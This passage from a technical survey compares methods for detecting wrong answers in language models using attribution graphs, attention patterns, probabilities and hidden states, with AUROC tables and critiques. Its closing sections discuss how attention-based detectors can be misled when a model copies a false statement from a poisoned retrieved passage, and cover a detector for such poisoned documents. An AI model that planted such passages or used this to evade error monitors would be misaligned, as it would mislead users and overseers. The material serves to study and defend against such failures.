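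An attribution graph shows how parts of a model's computation influence one another. The individual units in a language model are hard to interpret, so Zhao and colleagues first replaced the fully connected part of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. Each transcoder is a network trained to produce nearly the same output as the part it replaces. It has 131,072 units, called features, and at most 128 of them are active at once. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as multiplication.

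The graph has three kinds of node: the input tokens, the active features and the most probable next tokens. Each edge has a weight that measures how strongly one node influenced the other. CRV builds the graph at the last token of each reasoning step by tracing influence backward from the next-token scores, then keeps the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the total influence.

The classifier, a set of decision trees trained one after another, uses statistics from three groups:

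- **Global statistics:** the number of active features, the highest next-token probability, and the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread).
- **Node statistics:** the average and maximum activation of the features, their influence, and the number active in each layer.
- **Graph structure:** how densely the nodes are connected, whether a few nodes carry most of the influence, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to an output.

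In a test on arithmetic, CRV's three feature groups together gave an AUROC of 0.925. Removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883, removing the global statistics to 0.896, and removing the graph structure to 0.909, so the graph structure contributed least. The global statistics include the highest probability, so CRV adds to a confidence score rather than replacing it.

The data came from arithmetic expressions, logical expressions built from true and false values, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The baseline is the best of ten methods that use output scores or hidden states, and on all three tasks the best one used output scores.

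| Tested on | Best baseline | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

CRV beat the baselines on all three tasks when it was trained and tested on the same task. In five of the six cases where it was trained on one task and tested on another, it did worse than a baseline that needed no training. Training on all three tasks mostly fixed this for arithmetic and word problems, but that requires labeled examples of every task, much as the adversarial calibrators worked only after training on the attack.

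The baselines were also unusually weak. Probes on hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56, far below that of probes in other studies. For logic and word problems, the linear probe worked best on the layer that represents the tokens before the model processes them, so these probes had learned almost nothing from the model's computation. Wrong steps made up only 0.2% of the logic data and 1.2% of the arithmetic data, which may have made the probes harder to train.

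A high AUROC is also less useful when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, about 12 would be wrong, and CRV would find 11 of them and raise about 366 false alarms.

The labels for word problems are less reliable than the others because they came from a language model judge alone. For the other two tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the labels that the judge and a program agreed on. People who checked a sample of the judge's labels for these tasks agreed with the judge on 84% of steps, which is modest given that nearly all steps are correct. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake, so the researchers removed everything after the first wrong step.

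The researchers also used the graphs to correct individual errors. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These two examples show that a feature in the graph can cause an error, which correlations between graph statistics and wrong steps cannot establish. They do not show how often such corrections succeed.

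CRV takes far more computation than the baselines, because it requires training a transcoder for every layer and building a new graph for every reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a tool for studying errors rather than as a practical detector.

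## Attention patterns as features

A language model computes attention weights while it produces an answer, so a detector can use them with little extra computation. Snyder and colleagues used only the last layer's attention, but later detectors use the attention heads in every layer. Lookback Lens measures how much attention goes to the prompt rather than to the text the model has already written, and HeadEntropy measures how widely the attention is spread.

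### The lookback ratio

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to detect contextual hallucinations, where a model has the right facts in its prompt but writes something the prompt does not support. They reasoned that these are more likely when the model attends mainly to the words it has just written.

Suppose the context has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens of its response. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the lookback ratio for the next token is

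$$\mathrm{LR}_t^{l,h} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}, \qquad A(\text{context}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i, \qquad A(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} \alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the head's attention weight on token $i$. Both terms are averages per token, so the ratio is not the share of attention that falls on the context. If 100 context tokens get 60% of the attention and four new tokens get the other 40%, the averages are 0.006 and 0.1, and the ratio is only about 0.06. A head that attended equally to all 104 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5.

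The first token of a response has no earlier response tokens to attend to. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new language models through their attention maps, sets the second average to zero in this case, which makes the ratio 1 for every head. A single-token response would therefore give the detector no information.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the experiments, has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these averages to predict whether the context supported that stretch.

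The trained classifier only partly confirmed their reasoning. For some heads, more attention to the context predicted supported text, but for others it predicted unsupported text. When the researchers trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 with the most negative gave 0.744, and all the heads together gave 0.853. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may keep a response self-consistent, which requires attention to what the model has already written.

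### Support and correctness

The training data came from Llama-2-7B-Chat's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o judged whether the documents supported each response and marked any unsupported phrases. People checked samples of these judgments, and a majority of them agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers.

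These labels reflect whether the documents support an answer, not whether it is correct. Under its instructions, the judge could count an answer as true if the documents supported it, even if it differed from the reference answer. A wrong answer copied from an irrelevant document could therefore count as true, while a correct answer from the model's memory might not. However, the judge also saw the reference answers, which may have brought the labels closer to correctness.

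The difference matters most for misleading passages. A model may attend closely to a passage while copying a false statement from it, and Lookback Lens could then rate the answer as trustworthy.

### Transfer between tasks and models

Chuang and colleagues tested the detector in two ways. In the easier test, it judged phrases that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported. In the harder one, it judged every window of eight tokens, as it would have to in a real system. The table shows the AUROC after training on one task and testing on the other:

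| Features | Marked phrases, questions to summaries | Marked phrases, summaries to questions | Windows, questions to summaries | Windows, summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

On a new task, the lookback ratio and hidden state detectors were about equally good on marked phrases, but lookback ratios were clearly better on windows. When the detectors were trained and tested on the same task, hidden states were far better on windows, with AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.952 compared with 0.871 and 0.853. Attention seems to have contained less information about the training task, but more of what the detector learned from it was still useful on a new task.

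The researchers also applied the classifier to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 attention heads. They ran both models on the same text and, without using labels, fitted a linear regression to convert the larger model's ratios into the smaller model's. On marked phrases from Natural Questions, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a classifier trained on the larger model. The two models belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence that a detector would transfer to an unrelated model.

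In a further experiment, the detector chose among eight possible continuations after every eight tokens. The share of Natural Questions answered correctly rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, which suggests that support and correctness often go together when the documents contain the answer. But detectors based on hidden states raised the share to between 73.0% and 73.9%, so little of the gain was specific to attention.

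Part of the transfer result did not replicate. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) retrained Lookback Lens on summaries and tested it on questions, using windows and the same Llama-2 model. The AUROC was 0.521 on Natural Questions and 0.523 on HotpotQA, barely better than guessing, whereas the original paper reports 0.660. The classifiers that Chuang and colleagues released did no better. Transfer from questions to summaries did replicate, with AUROCs of 0.643 and 0.681 on two datasets.

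A difference in prompts may be the cause. Matys and colleagues point out that Lookback Lens counts attention to the entire prompt, including the instructions and question, so new wording can change the ratios. Their method, AggTruth, uses only attention to the passage. The simplest version adds up the weights each head gives to the passage tokens. Other versions measure how evenly those weights are spread, or how much each head's pattern differs from those of other heads in its layer.

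After training on summaries, the simplest version had an AUROC of 0.660 on Natural Questions and 0.724 on HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best version did better than hidden states on Natural Questions (0.853 versus 0.768) but worse on HotpotQA (0.766 versus 0.860). These figures are somewhat optimistic because Matys and colleagues used test results to choose among versions and subsets of heads. Their labels also concern support rather than correctness.

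### LapEigvals

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on correctness labels. Their method, LapEigvals, treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as links between them. For each token, it averages the attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens, then subtracts the token's attention to itself. A token that receives 0.20 on average and gives itself 0.05 has a value of 0.15.

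These values are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Finding eigenvalues usually takes a lot of computation, but here they lie on the matrix's diagonal because a token cannot attend to later ones. LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest values from each head, compresses them and passes them to a logistic regression.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on six question answering datasets ranged from 0.791 to 0.889. A detector trained on TriviaQA transferred well to some datasets that were new to it and poorly to others:

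| Tested on | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.702 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.522 | 0.829 |

Binkowski et al. compared LapEigvals only with other attention features. Chuang et al. and Matys et al. compared their attention features with hidden states and entailment models. None of the three papers used the answer's probability as a baseline, so they do not show whether attention features improve on it.

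### HeadEntropy

Ostmeier and colleagues did compare attention with output probabilities, and they labeled answers by correctness. For each head and token, their HeadEntropy feature is

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. If a head gives four tokens the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the squares add up to 0.9412 and the feature is about 0.06. If all four weights are 0.25, it is 0.75. Low values therefore mean concentrated attention, and high values mean diffuse attention.

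Averaging the feature over tokens gives one number per head. The simplest detector averages these numbers over all heads and treats a higher result as a sign of error, so it needs no labeled answers.

The reason for expecting diffuse attention to signal errors comes from how models learn. Attention weights are the softmax of raw scores. If the score for token $j$ changes slightly, its weight changes at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$. Adding these rates over all tokens gives

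$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The feature measures how much a small change in the scores would alter the head's attention. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that once a model has learned an association well, further training updates would barely change the attention patterns behind it. If an answer depends on patterns that are still easy to change, the model has probably not learned the relevant association well.

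They illustrate this with a parent who asks whether a child weighing 24 kg can take a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever. The model recommends half a tablet. The dose calculation is right, but doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with a fever because of its link to Reye's syndrome. According to the researchers, training had settled the attention connecting weight with dose, but not the attention connecting a low weight with the danger to children.

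To test the idea, the researchers examined five checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of OLMo-2-1B, a small model. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers attached. They then compared each checkpoint with the next and labeled questions by the change in the probability of the correct answer. The 10% with the largest gains were labeled learned, the bottom 10% were labeled unlearned, and the rest served as a control group.

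Attention on the learned questions became more concentrated relative to the control group in all four intervals, while attention on the unlearned questions changed as it did on the controls. The pooled change for learned questions was statistically clear ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$) but very small, at −0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also followed the same questions over time, whereas a detector has to compare different questions at one time, and attention may be diffuse for many other reasons.

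Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the argument. The feature measures how far a pattern would move if its scores changed, but a training update also depends on the size of the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. They therefore present the theory as motivation for the feature.

### Results without training

The experiments covered three Qwen3 models, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The datasets were TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MedMCQA (medical exam questions), FEVER (checking claims) and MATH (mathematics problems). The table shows the average AUROC of scores that need no training. Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities of the next token are:

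| | HeadEntropy | Token entropy | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By dataset* | | | |
| TriviaQA | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.719 (lookback ratio) |
| HotpotQA | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.621 (stated confidence) |
| MedMCQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.721 (attention score) |
| FEVER | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.645 (lookback ratio) |
| MATH | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.882 (attention score) |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.646 | 0.685 (attention score) |
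| *By model* | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.769 (attention score) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 (stated confidence) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.691 (attention score) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.773 (ICR) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 (stated confidence) |

The attention score is another statistic of the attention maps, and ICR measures how information flows into the hidden states from layer to layer.

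HeadEntropy had the highest average, but most of its lead over token entropy came from the Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy was barely better than guessing, while token entropy did well. Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers leave open why HeadEntropy did poorly on it.

A probe trained on Llama's individual head values had an AUROC of 0.879 on TriviaQA, so the heads contained information about errors that was lost in their plain average. This fits poorly with the theory that diffuse attention signals an error whichever head it occurs in.

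On HotpotQA, where the model must find the answer in a long context, HeadEntropy beat token entropy by only 0.011. Ostmeier and colleagues did not combine the two scores, so it is unknown how much attention would add to a calibrator that already uses probabilities.

Reasoning length might explain some of the feature's success on the Qwen3 models. The feature's maximum value for $n$ tokens is $1 - 1/n$, so longer texts allow more diffuse attention, and a model may write longer reasoning for questions that are hard for it. The baselines did not include reasoning length, although adding it would have been an easy way to test this.

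The plain average of the lookback ratios was even less consistent. Its AUROC was 0.719 on TriviaQA but 0.376 on MATH, where the model tended to attend less to the prompt when it answered correctly. This is plausible because each step of a mathematical solution depends on the steps before it.

### Trained probes on new datasets

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained probes on as many as 30,000 labeled answers from one dataset and tested them on the same dataset or on others that were new to the probe:

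| Features | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.867 | 0.74 | 0.131 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.818 | 0.65 | 0.176 |
| ICR | 0.767 | 0.49 | 0.274 |
| Hidden states | 0.868 | 0.62 | 0.299 |

HeadEntropy and hidden states performed equally well on the training dataset, but performance fell more than twice as much for hidden states on new datasets. On those datasets, the HeadEntropy probe was no better than a plain average over heads, with a difference of only 0.001. Training on labels from one dataset therefore did not help on another, so a user without labels for the new questions could use the plain average instead.

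The paper gives two AUROCs for the transferred hidden-state probe, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in the appendix. The main text concludes that untrained HeadEntropy matches this probe. However, the higher figure would imply a loss of about 0.13, but the reported loss is 0.299. The higher figure is also almost identical to the transferred HeadEntropy probe's result, so the main text may have attributed it to the wrong method. If so, HeadEntropy did considerably better than hidden states on new datasets.

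The grading may have inflated the results on the training datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA answers counted as correct only if they matched exactly, so a wordy answer was marked wrong even if it included the right name. Llama's HotpotQA answers averaged 48 tokens, although the prompt asked for one to five words. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognizing wordy answers, which would not help on a dataset with a different format.

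None of the papers on these four detectors reports a test on SQuAD-Adv or a similar attack. HeadEntropy could have the same weakness as Lookback Lens, because a model that copies a false statement may focus sharply on a few words of it. Both methods also average over tokens without recording which words received attention, so they cannot learn, as LimeCal could, that a name in the question had too little influence on the answer.

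HeadEntropy adds less than 1% overhead to running the model, but it needs access to the attention weights. Matys and colleagues acknowledge that FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention faster, does not provide them.

### Whether attention explains an answer

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention is not explanation. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes the two experiments behind this claim and disputes what they prove.

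Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, including gradients. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that they used simple recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and that the correlation with gradients was not necessarily strong. Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if such weights exist, the original weights cannot faithfully explain why the model made the prediction.

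Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search let each attention weight take any value independently. In a trained model, the weights come from parameters that were learned together with the rest of the network, so the model might never produce the alternative weights. They also rejected the assumption that only one explanation can be valid. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarizes it, attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

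*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who questioned in 2020 whether the dispute was worth having. They asked why anyone needs attention to be faithful when other methods already measure the importance of input words.

A detector can use attention weights, like attributions, even if they do not explain the answer. It does not matter if other weights would have led to the same answer, because the detector uses the weights the model computed.

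The dispute does affect how people should interpret a detector's score. A low lookback ratio may predict an unsupported answer, but it does not prove that the model answered without using the passage, and increasing its attention to the passage might not correct the answer.

Updating the base model is a risk for attention detectors, as it is for calibrators that use attributions. Jain and Wallace's search suggests that attention could change without visibly changing the answers, although Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection implies that ordinary training may rarely do this.

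## Attention, probabilities and hidden states compared on the same answers

Detectors that use attention, probabilities or hidden states are usually tested in separate papers with different questions, models and grading rules, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues computed all three kinds of features for the same answers, trained detectors on every combination of them, and reimplemented 23 earlier methods as baselines. Their main base model was Qwen3.5-9B, and they repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 E4B.

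### Four families of features

All the features come from the run in which the model wrote its answer, so they require no extra runs.

Hidden-state features are each token's hidden state at a single layer, which is chosen on validation data. Probability features are five numbers per token: the token's probability, its negative logarithm, the entropy of the distribution, the highest probability, and the gap between the two highest probabilities.

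Liu and colleagues computed attention features by dividing the text into passage, question and answer. For each attention head and each pair of parts, the features measure how much attention goes from the later part to the earlier one and how evenly it is spread. They therefore separate attention to the passage from attention to the question, whereas the lookback ratio combines the two.

Residual-stream features describe the two vectors that each layer adds to a token's hidden state. For each added vector $g$, the features are its length and the amount by which it raises the raw score of the token $v$ that the model wrote:

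$$\Delta(g) = \langle W_U[v],\; N(h+g) - N(h) \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state before the addition, $N$ is the model's final normalization, and $W_U[v]$ contains the weights that convert a normalized hidden state into a score for $v$.

The four feature families give 15 combinations, from a single family to all four. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each combination to output the probability that an answer is correct. They then built the full detector, BEATRICE, by repeatedly adding whichever network raised the validation AUROC most and training a final network to merge the outputs. They stopped when the best addition raised AUROC by less than 0.0005, which left three networks for Qwen.

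### Questions and labels

The detectors were trained on 10,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions usually need only one fact, were out-of-domain. It is unknown whether the base models had seen any of the datasets during their own training.

The base model answered each question twice, once closed-book and once with passages supplied with the datasets. For example, when asked which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel, Qwen answered "Moonstone" closed-book and "Diamond" with a passage. The detector gave the first answer a probability of 0.57 and the second 0.90.

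Because the two answers can differ, each setting had its own labels and detectors. Qwen3.5-27B assigned the labels, and requiring its three verdicts to agree removed only 2.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. Refusals counted as wrong.

### What each family adds

The table shows the AUROC for Qwen's answers with context:

| Detector | Training datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
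| Full detector | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Hidden states only | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| All families except hidden states | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.854 | 0.891 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier hidden-state probe | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.777 | 0.814 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.561 | 0.836 |
| Token entropy | 0.655 | 0.783 | 0.697 | 0.662 |
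| Perplexity | 0.621 | 0.549 | 0.538 | 0.598 |

Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. Perplexity depends on the average log probability of the tokens, so it is the baseline closest to MaxProb. Perplexity did poorly in every column, partly because, like semantic entropy and token entropy, it uses no training labels.

Hidden states provided most of the full detector's accuracy. In a paired comparison on the original passages, adding the other feature families to them raised AUROC by 0.016 on Natural Questions and 0.019 on TriviaQA, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The gains on PopQA (0.006) and the training datasets (0.005) were too small to distinguish from chance. Improving the network that processes the hidden states helped more than adding features. That network beat the SAPLMA probe by 0.017 to 0.037.

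The other feature families could replace hidden states fairly well. A detector without hidden states scored 0.022 lower on the training datasets and 0.042 lower on Natural Questions. Much of the information about correctness was therefore available from several sources.

Liu and colleagues also report that each weaker family correctly classified a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state network got wrong. This makes the families look more complementary than they were in practice. A weaker detector also gets some answers wrong that the hidden-state network gets right, and the merged detector has to distinguish the two cases.

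A network given both probabilities and attention beat the better of the two single-family networks in 17 of 20 comparisons across settings, base models and test sets. The median gain was 0.8 AUROC points on a 100-point scale, and the largest was 6.4 points, on closed-book TriviaQA. The gain over probabilities alone was at least as large in each comparison, and larger where attention was the better single family. This is some of the most direct evidence that attention adds information to probabilities, although the comparisons are not independent. Adding either probabilities or attention to hidden states gained almost nothing.

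One of the three networks selected for Qwen used features from the closed-book run, even though the detector was judging the answer Qwen gave with context. A version without any closed-book network did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.890 instead of 0.896 on Natural Questions. For Gemma, nine of the ten best three-network combinations had no closed-book network.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens. They retrained after removing the features of one part of the text at a time. Removing the answer's features lowered AUROC from 0.932 to 0.919 on the training datasets and from 0.930 to 0.903 on TriviaQA, while removing those of the question or the passage lowered it by at most 0.006 on those datasets. On Natural Questions, however, removing the answer, the passage or the question lowered AUROC by similar amounts (0.012, 0.013 and 0.016), which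 does not fit their conclusion.

### Text-only detectors

A detector might reach a high AUROC by recognizing easy questions or unlikely answers from their wording, without using the base model's internal features. To measure this, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers that received only the question, the answer and the passage as text. These controls serve a similar purpose to BowProp, the version of LimeCal without attributions. The table shows their AUROC with context:

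| Detector | Training datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Full detector | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

On the training datasets, the text-only detectors came within about 0.03 of the full detector and beat SAPLMA and Lookback Lens. The fine-tuned encoder did much worse out of domain, falling to 0.620 on Natural Questions. It had 110 million parameters, compared with about 4 million for the full detector, and had apparently learned patterns specific to the training datasets.

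Even the simple word-frequency model beat Lookback Lens on Natural Questions (0.819 versus 0.777), though not on PopQA. A high AUROC alone does not show that the attention features were useful, so a detector that uses attention needs a text-only baseline.

Part of the high in-domain AUROC probably came from recognizing the dataset. Given the original passages, Qwen answered 93% of HotpotQA questions, 89% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 51% of MuSiQue questions correctly. A detector that ranked answers only by their dataset's accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within single datasets, the full detector's AUROC was 0.829 on HotpotQA, 0.874 on MuSiQue and 0.954 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 0.717, 0.755 and 0.886 for Lookback Lens.

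### Grading errors and answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) showed that poor correctness labels can also make a detector look better than it is. The study tested detectors on short-answer questions with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and labeled the answers in two ways. The first method counted an answer as wrong if it had a low ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference. The second used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers.

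With Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but only 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the higher value, the drop is 31%. Averaged over three datasets, switching from ROUGE to the judge's labels lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.737 to 0.570 with Mistral but raised it slightly with Llama, from 0.715 to 0.725.

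Long answers explain much of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right, so a detector could do well by measuring length. People who checked 200 answers agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels based on ROUGE and 74% of those from the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures do not apply to answers in general.

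Length also helped predict errors under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.721 with Llama and 0.713 with Mistral. EigenScore, which uses hidden states, scored 0.747 and 0.694, while semantic entropy beat length with both models (0.773 and 0.732). So the paper's claim that length can rival complex detectors holds for some methods but not for the best one.

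The same checks should apply to detectors that use attention or attributions, although Janiak and colleagues did not test these. Liu and colleagues avoided the main problem by using a judge and asking for a final answer without an explanation. They did not use answer length as a baseline, but the text-only classifiers may have used some of the same information.

### Results with Gemma and retrieved passages

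Attention features were much more useful with Gemma than with Qwen. With the passages supplied, Lookback Lens beat the full detector on the training datasets (0.948 versus 0.935) and TriviaQA (0.971 versus 0.963). The full detector was better on PopQA (0.972 versus 0.954) and Natural Questions (0.946 versus 0.939).

Some caution is needed with Gemma's figures because the model often refused to answer. Refusals counted as wrong, so a detector could score better by recognizing them, which a user could do without a detector. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of methods that compare sampled answers to repeated refusals and wrong answers. Some of these methods did worse than guessing on Gemma.

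Lookback Lens lost its advantage when the passages came from a search system. Liu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of the six datasets, retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question, and reused the trained detectors without changes:

| Detector | Qwen, all datasets | Qwen, Natural Questions | Gemma, all datasets | Gemma, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.911 | 0.819 |
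| Best baseline overall (a hidden-state probe) | 0.852 | 0.770 | 0.847 | 0.696 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.745 | 0.662 |
| Token entropy | 0.599 | 0.614 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| Perplexity | 0.527 | 0.549 | 0.744 | 0.669 |

With Gemma, Lookback Lens did no better than perplexity, which needs no training or attention weights. The AUROC of Lookback Lens on Natural Questions had fallen from 0.939 to 0.662. The search results differed from the supplied passages in length, number and relevance, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. The full detector also did worse on Natural Questions than before, but it still led the baselines by a clear margin.

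### Decision flips

To find out how each feature family affected individual decisions, Liu and colleagues replaced one family's features with their averages in a trained network. They counted a flip whenever this moved the network's output across 0.5. For example, a network might accept an answer with the actual attention features but reject it with their averages.

Flip precision is the share of flips in which the network with all its features was right. Since there are only two possible decisions, the altered network was right in the remaining cases. A precision of 0.5 means that the family did as much harm as good, and a lower value means that it did more harm. The figures for Qwen were:

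| Family | Flip rate, with context | Flip precision, with context | Flip rate, closed-book | Flip precision, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 66.8% | 0.964 | 38.5% | 0.598 |
| Probabilities | 2.8% | 0.583 | 3.9% | 0.746 |
| Residual stream | 7.4% | 0.897 | 12.0% | 0.556 |
| Attention | 6.5% | 0.809 | 3.4% | 0.569 |

With context, the attention features changed about 65 of every 1,000 decisions, improving 53 and worsening 12. Probabilities changed 28, improving 16 and worsening 12. Without context (closed-book), probabilities were more reliable than attention. The same reversal occurred with Gemma, where attention had a precision of 0.733 with context and 0.310 closed-book.

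The flip rate for hidden states overstates how much the detector needed them, because the network had never trained on averaged features. A detector retrained without hidden states lost only 0.022 AUROC on these datasets. The other families mostly caused flips when the output from the rest of the network was already close to the decision threshold.

No small group of attention heads was responsible for the effect. Liu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the detector and found that the eight most important heads received 8.6% of the total attribution, compared with 6.3% if attribution had been spread equally across all heads. Averaging out those eight heads affected the detector no more than averaging out eight random ones.

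### Answers copied from the passage

The flips also revealed what the attention features were responding to. They favored answers that appeared word for word in the passage, whether or not those answers were right:

| Measure | Training datasets | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, closed-book | 29.4% | 42.7% | 70.8% |
| Right answers, with context | 78.4% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
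| Wrong answers that appeared in the passage | 34.0% | 45.1% | 34.7% |
| Attention flip precision, all answers | 0.809 | 0.672 | 0.607 |
| Attention flip precision, wrong answers in the passage | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention flip precision, right answers not in the passage | 0.613 | 0.500 | 0.040 |

On the training datasets, the passages usually helped the model, so an answer copied from one was likely to be right. On Natural Questions, the passages lowered the model's accuracy, and nearly half of its wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage. The precision of attention flips fell from 0.809 to 0.672.

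When the answer was in the passage but wrong, the precision was only 0.111 on the training datasets and zero on the other two. Zero means that every time attention changed a decision about such an answer, it made the network accept an answer it would otherwise have rejected. Attention also caused the opposite error on TriviaQA, where the model could often answer from memory. When a right answer was missing from the passage, nearly every decision that attention changed became a rejection.

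Liu and colleagues don't report the number of flips in each group, so these precisions may be imprecise estimates. The pattern is still consistent across the three test sets, and it explains how attention can be useful on average but harmful when a passage misleads the model.

A passage that states a false answer, such as a poisoned passage naming the wrong person, would create these conditions. If the model copies the name, the attention features should push the detector toward accepting the answer. These features might also help little on SQuAD-Adv, because the true and the fake answer both appear in the passage. However, Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial passages, and the wrong answers on Natural Questions came from ordinary ones. Hidden states may partly compensate for misleading attention features, since the full detector still had an AUROC of 0.896 on Natural Questions.

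### Recent tests with misleading passages

No published study appears to have tested whether attention or attribution features can identify wrong answers when someone has planted a false statement in the passage. Several similar papers either predict something other than correctness or use a different kind of distraction.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, trained a detector called D-SCAN to recognize poisoned passages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five retrieved documents per question and, in half of the tests, replaced two of them with documents written to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. For each document $k$, they added up the attention it received while the model wrote its answer and divided the total by the document's length. They converted the results into shares $w_k$ that add up to 1, then calculated their entropy:

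$$H = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k$$

The entropy of attention is 1.61 when five documents receive equal shares and 1.23 when one receives 60% and the others 10% each. Attention was more concentrated when some of the documents were poisoned, and a linear classifier used this difference along with similar statistics for individual tokens.

With features from ten sampled answers, D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.934 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.833 on HotpotQA and 0.906 on MuSiQue. With one answer, the figures were 0.874, 0.801 and 0.881. With no training, Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well as the single-answer version (0.854, 0.788 and 0.850), though three other models used in the same way did much worse.

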